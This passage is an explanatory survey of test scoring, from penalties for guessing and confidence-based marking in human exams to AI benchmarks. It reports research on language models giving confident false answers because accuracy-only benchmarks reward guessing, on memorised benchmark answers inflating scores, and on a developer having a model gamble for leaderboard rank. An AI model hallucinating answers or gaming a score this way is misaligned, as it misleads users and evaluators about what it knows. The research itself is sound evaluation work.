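The oldest method, known as *correction for guessing* or *formula scoring*, deducts a fraction of a mark for each wrong answer and nothing for a blank. On a question with *C* options the fraction is 1/(*C* − 1), so a five-option question carries a quarter-point penalty. A blind guess is right one time in five and has an expected mark of

(1/5 × 1) − (4/5 × 1/4) = 0.

*Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* (Frary, 1988), a teaching guide for examiners, gives the example of a student who gets 25 of 50 five-option questions right and 12 wrong, and leaves 13 blank. The student's score is 25 − 12/4 = 22. In effect, the formula treats the 12 wrong answers as the unlucky part of 15 blind guesses and subtracts the three marks earned by the lucky ones.

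Students often know enough to rule something out, however, and then the penalty is too small to deter them.

| Wrong options ruled out (of four) | Chance of being right | Expected mark for answering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0 |
| One | 25% | 0.06 |
| Two | 33% | 0.17 |
| Three | 50% | 0.38 |
| Four | 100% | 1 |

A quarter-point penalty puts the confidence threshold for answering at 20%, the success rate of a blind guess. A student who is 25% sure and one who is 99% sure should both answer, and they get the same mark if they are right. Correction for guessing therefore removes the expected gain from blind guessing but doesn't reward calibration.

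Examiners used to tell candidates not to guess if they were unsure. In 1967 the psychometrician Frederick Davis objected that candidates who followed this advice lost marks. Someone who can rule out two options on each of 24 five-option questions will gain four marks, on average, by guessing among the rest. Examiners later told candidates to leave a question blank only if they would be guessing wildly among all the options.

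If nobody leaves a blank, the penalty doesn't change the ranking. On a 50-question test, 30 right answers become 25 marks and 40 become 37.5. The penalty can improve the test only if it leads people to skip questions they would have guessed blindly, which takes some luck out of the scores. Frary found that the measured benefits were small and inconsistent. He thought the method unsuitable for most classroom tests, but worth considering for very difficult or very rushed ones, where many candidates would otherwise have to guess.

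### Confidence-based marking at University College London

In 1994 University College London (UCL) introduced a scheme that asks medical students how sure they are of each answer. Gardner-Medwin, in *Confidence-Based Marking*, describes how it works. The student picks a confidence level of 1, 2 or 3 and receives these marks:

| Confidence level | Right | Wrong | Expected mark if the chance of being right is *p* |
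|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *p* |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 4*p* − 2 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | 9*p* − 6 |

Level 2 overtakes level 1 when 4*p* − 2 = *p*, at *p* = 2/3, or 67%. Level 3 overtakes level 2 when 9*p* − 6 = 4*p* − 2, at *p* = 4/5, or 80%. Going from level 1 to level 2 risks two marks to gain one, and going from level 2 to level 3 risks four more to gain one more. Under the usual formula, penalties of 2 and 4 correspond to these same thresholds.

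Marking schemes that look similar can give students different incentives. Gardner-Medwin criticises a scheme with the same rewards but penalties of 1, 2 and 3. The expected marks at the three levels are then 2*p* − 1, twice that, and three times that, so a student should choose level 3 whenever *p* is above 50% and leave the question blank otherwise. Students who honestly chose a lower level when *p* was above 50% would expect fewer marks than classmates who overstated their confidence.

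UCL labelled the confidence levels with numbers because words such as "very sure" mean different things to different people, the same problem Sherman Kent had found with "serious possibility". Students rarely thought in explicit probabilities, but they had plenty of practice online, where they got feedback after each answer and could see how often they were right at each level.

Most students became well calibrated, in that their success rate at each confidence level fell within the range where that level gives the highest expected mark. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) covers 17 medical exams, each with 250 to 300 true/false questions and more than 300 students. To see how many marks students lost through miscalibration, Gardner-Medwin re-marked answers at the level the student should have chosen. Correcting overconfidence raised the score by more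 than two percentage points in 3.1% of papers, and correcting underconfidence did so in 18%. Like the Canadian intelligence analysts, these students erred toward caution. Students may be less well calibrated on other kinds of question. *Certainty-based marking at UCL and Imperial College* (Gardner-Medwin and Curtin, 2006) reports overconfidence in practice tests where students had to choose the single best answer from several. They may have been rightly sure that the options they rejected were wrong, and carried that confidence over to the one they chose.

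The confidence marks were also more reliable than a count of right answers. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently an exam's questions rank the students, averaged 0.924 for confidence marks and 0.887 for the count. The correlation between scores on odd-numbered and even-numbered questions was 0.859 for confidence marks and 0.814 for the count.

Part of that consistency could be temperament, since a bold student will be bold in both halves of the exam. A more revealing test is how well confidence marks on one half predict the number of right answers on the other. They predicted it slightly better than the plain count did, with a correlation of 0.829 against 0.814. *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores* (Gardner-Medwin, 2013) shows the same contrast for a later version of the marks. These predicted scores of their own kind as well as an ordinary exam with 57% more questions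 would, but improved the prediction of plain accuracy by only 16%. The inventor of the scheme produced nearly all of this evidence. *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation* (Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues, 2019) reports an independent trial in which students liked a course more when its practice tests used the scheme, but did no better in the final exam.

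Few other institutions have used the scheme for marks that count. Imperial College London offered it for revision but told students that their exams did not use it. Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj (2022), in *The Reliability and Medical Students' Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking*, surveyed medical students in Ljubljana. Of these students, 78% thought the scheme fair and 94% thought it useful, though they would have needed more practice before a graded exam. At UCL, the scheme also made results look worse, because a student with 80% of answers right typically received only about half the maximum mark. In 2013, Gardner-Medwin addressed this by reporting ordinary accuracy plus or minus a small bonus for good or bad judgement of confidence.

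### Why the SAT and Chile dropped their penalties

The largest testing bodies have moved away from such penalties. In March 2014 the College Board (2014) announced that, from spring 2016, its US university admissions test, the SAT, would no longer deduct points for wrong answers. It called the new method a "simpler, more transparent model" and encouraged students to answer every question. At the same time, the test cut the options per question from five to four, which raised the chance of a correct blind guess from 20% to 25%.

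The Board wanted to remove some of the strategy from taking the test, according to Education Week (2014). It did not say that the penalty had made scores less accurate. It had become concerned about costly test preparation, and tutors can easily teach students when to guess. The SAT was also competing with the ACT, which about 1.8 million students in the class of 2013 took, compared with 1.7 million for the SAT. The Christian Science Monitor's *College Board changes SAT to look a lot more like ACT* noted that the redesign made the two tests more alike.

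*The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap* (Coffman and Klinowski, 2020) examines what happened when Chile stopped penalising wrong answers on its national admissions test. Women had skipped more questions than men when wrong answers were penalised, and this gap shrank after the change. The gap in scores also narrowed, though mainly among high performers and in mathematics, social science and chemistry.

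### Knowledge or willingness to take risks

The Chilean result suggests that penalties had partly measured something other than knowledge. Baldiga's experiment *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* tested this directly with practice questions from an SAT history test. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers, but when there was one, women skipped significantly more questions than men, although the two groups knew the material equally well and were equally confident. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions scored worse.

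Differences in attitude to risk explained less than half of the gap. Other studies also suggest that timidity about penalties doesn't fully explain such gaps. Iriberri and Rey-Biel, in *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, analysed about 10,000 mathematics tests in which a blank earned a point on half of the questions and nothing on the rest. Girls skipped more than boys even where a guess could only help, and the gap widened where a blank earned a point. In Turkish admissions tests, *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests* found that women skipped more only in the quantitative track. Within that track the gap was larger in mathematics and reversed in literature, a pattern that a fixed dislike of risk does not easily explain.

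Defenders of penalties reply that skipping questions need not do much harm. Perrone and Funk (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, randomly varied which questions carried penalties in a microeconomics exam taken by more than 500 students in Spain. Women did better than men on both parts of the exam, and their lead was larger on the part with penalties. Risk-averse students answered differently but did not score lower overall.

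The arithmetic of formula scoring shows how both sides could be right. A cautious student who skips ten five-option questions gives up only 0.6 marks on average after ruling out one option on each, but 3.75 marks after narrowing each to two options. Students who know a good deal but are not certain therefore lose the most marks by being cautious, which may be why high performers gained most in Chile.

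Gardner-Medwin argues that confidence-based marking avoids the dilemma because level 1 carries no penalty, so students never have a reason to leave a blank. Among 190 women and 141 men at UCL, he found no significant gender difference in how often answers at each confidence level were right, in either practice or exams. Most were experienced with the scheme, so beginners might differ.

A student's attitude to risk can still affect which level they choose. A student who is 85% sure expects 1.65 marks at level 3 and 1.4 at level 2, but a wrong answer loses six marks at level 3 and only two at level 2. Someone who dislikes large losses may reasonably choose level 2 and give up the extra quarter-mark. UCL's students used level 3 more cautiously in exams than in practice, so their choices depended on the stakes as well as on what they knew. Anxious or desperate candidates may want something other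 than the highest expected score. Frary advises guessing at every opportunity when a candidate needs a score far above their ability.

Removing penalties does not make a test neutral, either. In May 2026, Petrova's *Women score higher than men on fluid intelligence tests* reported an experiment by the economist Glenn Harrison and colleagues. Women outscored men when participants could spread their answer across the options according to their confidence and earned money for doing it well. Forcing everyone to pick one option had hidden part of what the women knew.

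### When the test-taker is a machine

Some of these problems arise only with human candidates. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which tried exam scoring schemes on 31 language models, points out that models do not have test anxiety. A model also does not lose a university place if it skips too many questions, so the strongest objection to penalties, that they treat some groups of people unfairly, does not apply to models.

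Knowledge is also easier to separate from caution in models than in people. To compare scores with and without a penalty, Frary had to imagine candidates who sat the same test twice with no memory of the first sitting. A researcher can give a model the same test again in a new session, and can repeat this with as many different penalties as necessary.

*Check The Scoreboard* let models abstain and deducted 1/(*C* − 1) points for each wrong answer. On school science questions, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.94 with the ranking by plain accuracy. The correlation was 0.95 under UCL's scheme and 0.93 when only the wording of the ordinary instructions changed. Frary's argument implies that the rankings will be similar when candidates seldom skip questions, and the models rarely abstained on these easy ones.

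Caution can still distort a model's score. Command-R+, an older Cohere model, abstained more than any other model on all three sets of questions. On one set with four options per question, it was right 75.1% of the time under ordinary scoring. Under the one-third-point penalty, it would have scored 0.668 if it had answered every question with that accuracy, but it scored 0.618. GPT-5, which rarely abstained, scored 0.920, almost exactly the result of the same calculation for that model. Part of the gap between the two models is therefore probably due to how readily they answer, although the change of prompt could also have affected their accuracy.

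This tendency comes from training and instructions, so developers can change it, and researchers can try to measure it separately. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), for example, includes instructions for writing questions that test whether a model prefers a gamble to a safer option with a higher expected value.

A model may also misapply the rule. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions from the JEE, an Indian engineering entrance exam, told it the marking scheme and let it skip questions. It gained fewer marks than it had without these instructions (404 instead of 489) and lost more to penalties (206 instead of 181), so its total fell from 308 to 198. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but its result shows why an examiner can't assume that a candidate who knows the penalty will respond sensibly to it.

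A developer can coach an AI model in test strategy, as a tutor coaches a student, by training it to abstain as often as a known penalty makes worthwhile. The developer of a weaker model may also have it gamble for first place on a leaderboard, much as teams could in ECMWF's weekly rankings.

Reused questions could be a worse problem for machines than for students. Gardner-Medwin and Curtin warned that confidence-based marking makes it riskier to reuse published questions, because having seen an answer before is one of the best reasons to be sure of it. A public benchmark's questions and answers may be in a language model's training data, and the model would then earn full marks at the highest confidence level for memorised answers.

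## AI benchmarks that reward guessing, and the proposal to state the penalty

AI benchmarks usually rank models by the share of questions answered correctly. This score rewards a model for never answering "I don't know", just as Finley's count of correct forecasts rewarded never predicting a tornado.

Language models sometimes give confident, plausible answers that are false, which researchers call *hallucinations*. In November 2025, researchers asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for, and all three answered wrongly instead of abstaining. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

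The example comes from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 paper in *Nature* in which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues partly blame benchmarks for hallucinations. They posted an earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, as a preprint in September 2025. Three of the four authors have worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

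Under right-or-wrong grading, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes. If a question has a finite number of possible answers and one of them is right, at least one must have some chance of being right, so giving that answer has an expected score above zero.

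Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 55 right and 45 wrong. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence threshold | Model A | Model B | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 55 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −80 | 20 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −350 | −40 | 0 |

Model A outscores B only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than a seventh of a point, which corresponds to a threshold below 12.5%. If the two models have the same knowledge, A's 40 extra answers are guesses, and only five of them (12.5%) were right. At a penalty of 9, even B would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, because only 83% of its answers were right and the threshold is 90%.

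Two of OpenAI's models show the same reversal on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. Developers often advertise plain accuracy on SimpleQA, although it wasn't meant to be reported this way.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
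| o4-mini, told never to abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |

With no rule stated, o4-mini had the higher accuracy. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its earlier deficit had come from abstaining more often. Those abstentions were reasonable, since only about 9% of the additional answers it gave under this instruction were right.

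### Popular benchmarks and the models they favour

In June 2025 Kalai and colleagues looked at how four influential leaderboards treated abstentions. The leaderboards used ten benchmarks between them, including science exams, mathematics problems and programming tasks. A table in the preprint shows that nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, for example, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, a model that answers "I don't know" gets the same zero as one that submits a broken fix.

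The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders. These graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, which also rewards guessing.

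One of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, reports calibration error as well as accuracy. Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that gave only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, would be perfectly calibrated. Its confidence ratings would also get a perfect Brier score. A benchmark that scores confidence therefore still has to measure how many questions the model can answer correctly.

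The survey is well over a year old, and some newer leaderboards penalize errors. It also covered only the most prominent rankings. HELM, one of the four projects behind those rankings, had a separate safety leaderboard that included questions for which the correct response is that the answer can't be determined. But developers paid most attention to the main benchmarks. Google's description of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model and several OpenAI announcements quoted results from many of them.

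Kalai and colleagues argue that these scores influence the choice of training data, model designs and algorithms, so a technique that makes a model abstain more appears to make it worse. The researchers don't measure how much hallucination this influence causes. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though abstaining lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA, so a lower score evidently doesn't always prevent a release.

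Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, considers a broader version of this objection. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all made their models better at abstaining by training them for honesty, without waiting for benchmarks to change. Ravikumar accepts this but thinks such training will not be enough, partly because Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. That average comes from only two pairs of models, so it is weak evidence that better benchmarks are necessary, though better benchmarks would still remove one reason to guess.

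More accurate models won't remove the problem by themselves. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the preprint, lists the belief that they will among common misconceptions. A model can't find some facts, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it, and a plain accuracy score still rewards guessing at them.

Kalai and colleagues separately argue that hallucinations begin in *pretraining*, the first stage of building a language model, when developers train it to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. Pretraining minimises a logarithmic score, which is proper, so the model tends to become calibrated in predicting text. A calibrated model that has never seen a person's birthday will still complete "was born on" with some plausible date. The researchers prove that, for facts that follow no pattern, the error rate should be at least roughly the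 share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text, even if the text contains no errors. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get capital cities wrong, because they appear so often. This result applies only to models fresh from pretraining, since later training can teach a model to abstain.

### Stating the penalty in the question

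Some AI researchers had already deducted points for wrong answers, as examiners do, but usually without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose an *open rubric*, in which each question includes the scoring rule for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

The preprint stated the rule as a penalty for wrong answers, while the *Nature* paper mostly gives credit for abstaining. If the threshold is 75%, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and multiplying by four gives 1, 0 and −3, which is the same rule stated as a 3-point penalty. The preprint misprints this penalty as 2. The researchers found the credit easier to explain, since a model that gets 0.75 points for abstaining should obviously answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

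Stating the rule avoids an argument about how heavily to penalize mistakes. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift, so no single hidden penalty suits every question. With a hidden threshold, whether a cautious or a bold model does best depends on the penalty. Stating the threshold makes the same policy best under every penalty, which is to answer when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold. The threshold can also be zero, which means the model should always make its best guess. A model that is cautious in ordinary use would then no longer lose to a bolder one just for being cautious.

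Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks such as SWE-bench to adopt open rubrics. They doubt that adding specialised hallucination tests would help, because developers could do badly on them and still advertise a high score on the main benchmarks.

### The SimpleQA experiment

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would change a developer's decisions, using a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise, it abstains. The researchers tried this check with four leading models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each cell in the table shows the average score without the check, then with it.

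| Model | No rule stated, penalty 0 | No rule stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

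With no rule stated, the check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to 14%. It also cut accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score under both penalties.

The second column shows that a hidden penalty would also have favoured the check. Stating the rule changed the models' behaviour more when they answered without the check. For example, mentioning the penalty in the question raised GPT-5's score at penalty 1 from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions when no rule was stated. Its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the question included an instruction never to abstain, and its gap behind Grok 4 shrank from 12 percentage points to 3.

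The gain of one or two points at penalty 0 came from a substitute for the original check. Abstaining can't raise the score when errors aren't penalized, so the researchers instead had the model choose the better of its two answers. The original check might still have reduced accuracy.

All four models did badly under the higher penalties. The table gives their scores without the check when the question stated the rule.

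| Model | Penalty 3 (threshold 75%) | Penalty 9 (threshold 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0 |

A model with a negative score at penalty 3 got less than 75% of its answers right, although it was told to abstain unless it was at least 75% sure. The models were therefore overconfident or did not follow the rule. The check raised their scores at these penalties too.

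The experiment used default settings and one benchmark of short factual questions. It did not test open rubrics on the programming and mathematics benchmarks that developers advertise most, where it may be harder to tell right answers, wrong answers and abstentions apart.

### Which threshold to use

People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, and Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary benchmark questions are more realistic in this respect. A model could learn to follow a stated threshold of 75% and still guess confidently when someone asks about a medicine without mentioning a threshold. Their experiment did not test whether practice with stated rules changes how a model behaves without them.

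A benchmark could instead hide the penalty and vary it by question, which would test whether models can estimate how serious a mistake would be. Someone would then have to set the penalty for each mistake. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models avoid this difficulty by only ranking the outcomes, with a right answer better than no answer and no answer better than a wrong one.

Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained also leaves out useful answers in between, such as "I would guess 1850, but I'm not sure". Kalai and colleagues would like benchmarks to handle these too. Long answers are even harder to score, because one reply can contain dozens of statements of varying certainty. For this reason, Ravikumar limits his proposals to questions with a single definite answer.

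Even on such questions, the choice of penalty can change which model ranks first. Ravikumar rescored published SimpleQA results for eight older models at penalties of 1 and 2. Four of the models appear here, with scores per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
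| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, o1-preview scored highest of the eight models. With a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet scored highest, although it answered only a quarter of the questions and got most of those wrong. A model that never answered would have outscored all eight at both penalties. The models were not told about the penalties, so the scores measure how cautious they were by default, not how well they could have adapted to them.

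Ravikumar recommends that leaderboards publish scores for a range of penalties. A hospital and a quiz team could then each use the ranking that fits how serious a wrong answer is for them, much as two growers with different costs can use the same frost probability. The range also shows where each model stops being worth consulting, which happens once the threshold exceeds the share of the answers it gives that are right.

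High penalties also require accurate answer keys. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. If each of these errors caused a right answer to be marked wrong, a model that knew every answer would score 93.5 out of 100 under plain accuracy and 35 with a penalty of 9.

### Testing whether models follow the threshold

An open rubric can reward calibration only if models respond to the threshold it states. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 *checkpoints* (versions of a model saved at different stages of its training) from four families of small open models: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The test used 1,000 short factual questions from the datasets TriviaQA and PopQA.

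Moon counts a model as complying if it answers exactly when its own probability of being right exceeds the threshold. Researchers can't observe that probability directly, but they can check whether the model's behavior is consistent with compliance. As the threshold rises, the model should answer the same number of questions or fewer. If it declines a question at a 50% threshold, it should also decline that question at 90%, unless changing the threshold also changed its probability of being right.

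Moon also added one line to the prompt for 500 of the questions: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained.

| | No rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 checkpoints, without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Average of 12 checkpoints, with the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Final OLMo 3, without the line | 12% | 80% | 70% | 68% |
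| Final OLMo 3, with the line | 58% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Final Tulu 3, without the line | 2% | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| Final Tulu 3, with the line | 23% | 82% | 76% | 78% |

At the 75% threshold, the line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. That increase alone does not show that the models had become careful, because raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point with the line and *reduced* it by 5.5 points without it.

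Without the line, the models' decisions were also inconsistent. No fixed belief could explain the decisions on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the final OLMo 3 model. For example, a model might abstain at one threshold but answer at a higher one. Such reversals were rare with the line, because the models abstained on nearly every question.

A model that always abstains could in principle be complying, if it estimates that almost all its answers are less than 50% likely to be right. With the line and a 50% threshold, the final OLMo 3 model declined 483 of the 500 questions. When Moon made it answer those 483, it got 32% right. Declining them all was better than answering them all, but a model that could identify which answers were likely to be right would have answered many of them.

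The models may have understood the rule but been unable to estimate their own chances of being correct. To check, Moon showed them one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, stated the threshold, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the probability is 70%, a compliant model gives the answer at a 50% threshold and abstains at 90%. On a measure where following the threshold perfectly scores 1 and ignoring it scores 0, the checkpoints averaged 0.037. The measure is strict, since a model that responds gradually instead of switching at the threshold also scores low. Some models also relied partly on their own assessment of the answer, not just on the probability Moon supplied. Still, the average rose only to 0.182 when Moon removed the question and answer and posed the choice in the abstract.

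Small changes in wording had larger effects than the threshold. At the 75% threshold, the checkpoints abstained on 24% of questions when the prompt described the rule as a 3-point penalty, and on 35% and 10% under two other paraphrases. They abstained on 55% when the prompt gave no threshold and just told them to say "I don't know" if they did not know.

Abstentions were difficult to count. Without the added line, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and SmolLM3 almost never declared an abstention in their first sentence, so Moon's main grader, another language model, inferred nearly all of their abstentions from the content of their replies. For one reasoning model outside the main group, the grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a simple search for phrases such as "I don't know" counted 1%. Under a penalty of 3, a difference that large could greatly change a model's score.

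Moon reviews earlier tests of stated penalties, which also found weak or partial responses. Wu and colleagues found that leading models refused more questions as the penalty grew, but not by the right amount. The models chose better when the researchers separated the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. In a test called RiskEval, abstention hardly changed with the penalty. Kumaran and colleagues found that large models abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even when the threshold was only 10%. In another study, I-CALM, rewarding abstention had much more influence than penalizing errors.

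### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model doesn't apply the threshold, a separate program can. Moon had each checkpoint answer every question, then asked in a new chat whether the answer was correct and recorded the probability that the model gave to "True". These probabilities were poorly calibrated, so Moon corrected them using questions with known answers, much as Siegert's method replaces a forecaster's stated probabilities with observed frequencies. The program then gave the answer only if the corrected probability exceeded the threshold.

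| Threshold | Answered, with the "I abstain" line | Answered, outside threshold | Score, with the line | Score, outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (penalty 1) | 7% | 46% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 75% (penalty 3) | 9% | 17% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 90% (penalty 9) | 8% | 4% | −0.05 | 0.01 |

With this method, the model never answers more questions as the threshold rises. The method clearly scored better at the 50% threshold, mainly because the model answered more questions. When Moon compared equal numbers of answers, the method showed no clear advantage in choosing which questions to answer. The difference at 75% was too small to distinguish from chance.

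These results depended on correcting the probabilities with questions from the same datasets as the test. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the program answered 29% of questions at the 75% threshold and scored worse than always abstaining. When the correction was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the program was too cautious, though it still beat the added line at the 50% threshold. The datasets differ in topic, difficulty and how well known their subjects are, so Moon could not say which difference mattered. In ordinary use, questions don't come from a fixed dataset, so nobody knows in advance which correction will fit.

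Moon also trained the final OLMo 3 model on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, a threshold it had not been trained on, even though it should answer more questions when the threshold is lower. Training on four thresholds largely fixed this problem. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions the retrained model answered at the 75% threshold from 5% to 93%.

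The study covers only small models, and some of the larger ones did better in some cases. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 scored higher at the 75% threshold than it would have by always abstaining. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 responded fairly well when told the probability that an answer was right. But on real questions with the added line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rate by only about three percentage points.

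The four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment generally abstained more as the threshold rose. On a later version of SimpleQA, none of Moon's four final small models abstained detectably more at 90% than at 75%. The two experiments used different questions and graders, so their scores are only roughly comparable. The results suggest that more capable models adjust in the right direction when told the penalty, but that in early 2026 even the best still answered too often when the penalty for errors was high.

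## AI scoreboards that charge for errors or ask for probabilities

A few AI leaderboards already deduct points for errors, ask models how sure they are, or have them assign probabilities to future events. Their results show how much the rankings differ from those based only on counting right answers, and where a developer could exploit the new scores.

### AA-Omniscience

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, in November 2025. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Models answer without a search engine or other tools. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model then sorts the replies into correct (*c*), partially correct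 (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and not attempted (*a*). The main score is

index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. Most people would call themselves "confident" only well above that, so the instructions may make a model more cautious than is best for its score.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate":

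hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to get right. It is easy to mistake for the share of the model's answers that are wrong. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a low hallucination rate of 26%, but it got 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong, so more than half of its answers were false. GPT-5.5 later had a rate of 86%, but it got 57% right and about 37% wrong, so its answers were more likely to be true than Haiku's.

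Only three of the 36 models in the launch results scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, although its accuracy was 36% and Grok 4 and GPT-5 both reached 39%. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but add that even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

In April 2026 GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model but ranked third on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience*. The hallucination rates in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). The share of wrong answers and the accuracy of the other two models are calculated from the formulas.

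| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | about 55% | about 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 46% | about 20% | 36% | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | about 37% | 86% | 20 |

GPT-5.5 loses its lead over Gemini once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about an eighth of a point. With a penalty of 3 points, all three models would have scored below zero.

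GPT-5.5's index was 14 points higher than its predecessor's, mostly because it answered more questions correctly and only slightly because it guessed less often. A score that penalises errors can therefore rise substantially even if the model gets little better at declining questions it would get wrong.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the questions with a harder set of 3,000. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, the new name for the index, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% implies that it got about 59% right and under 5% wrong, while Fable 5.1 got about 22% wrong. The same answers would have earned these scores under other penalties:

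| Penalty for a wrong answer | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 | 0 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 17 | −130 | 0 |

In an experiment by Kalai and colleagues early in 2026, every model scored below zero when wrong answers carried a penalty of 9, even when the question stated the penalty. Gemini 4 Carbon seems much better at identifying questions it can't answer correctly, though it was tested on different questions.

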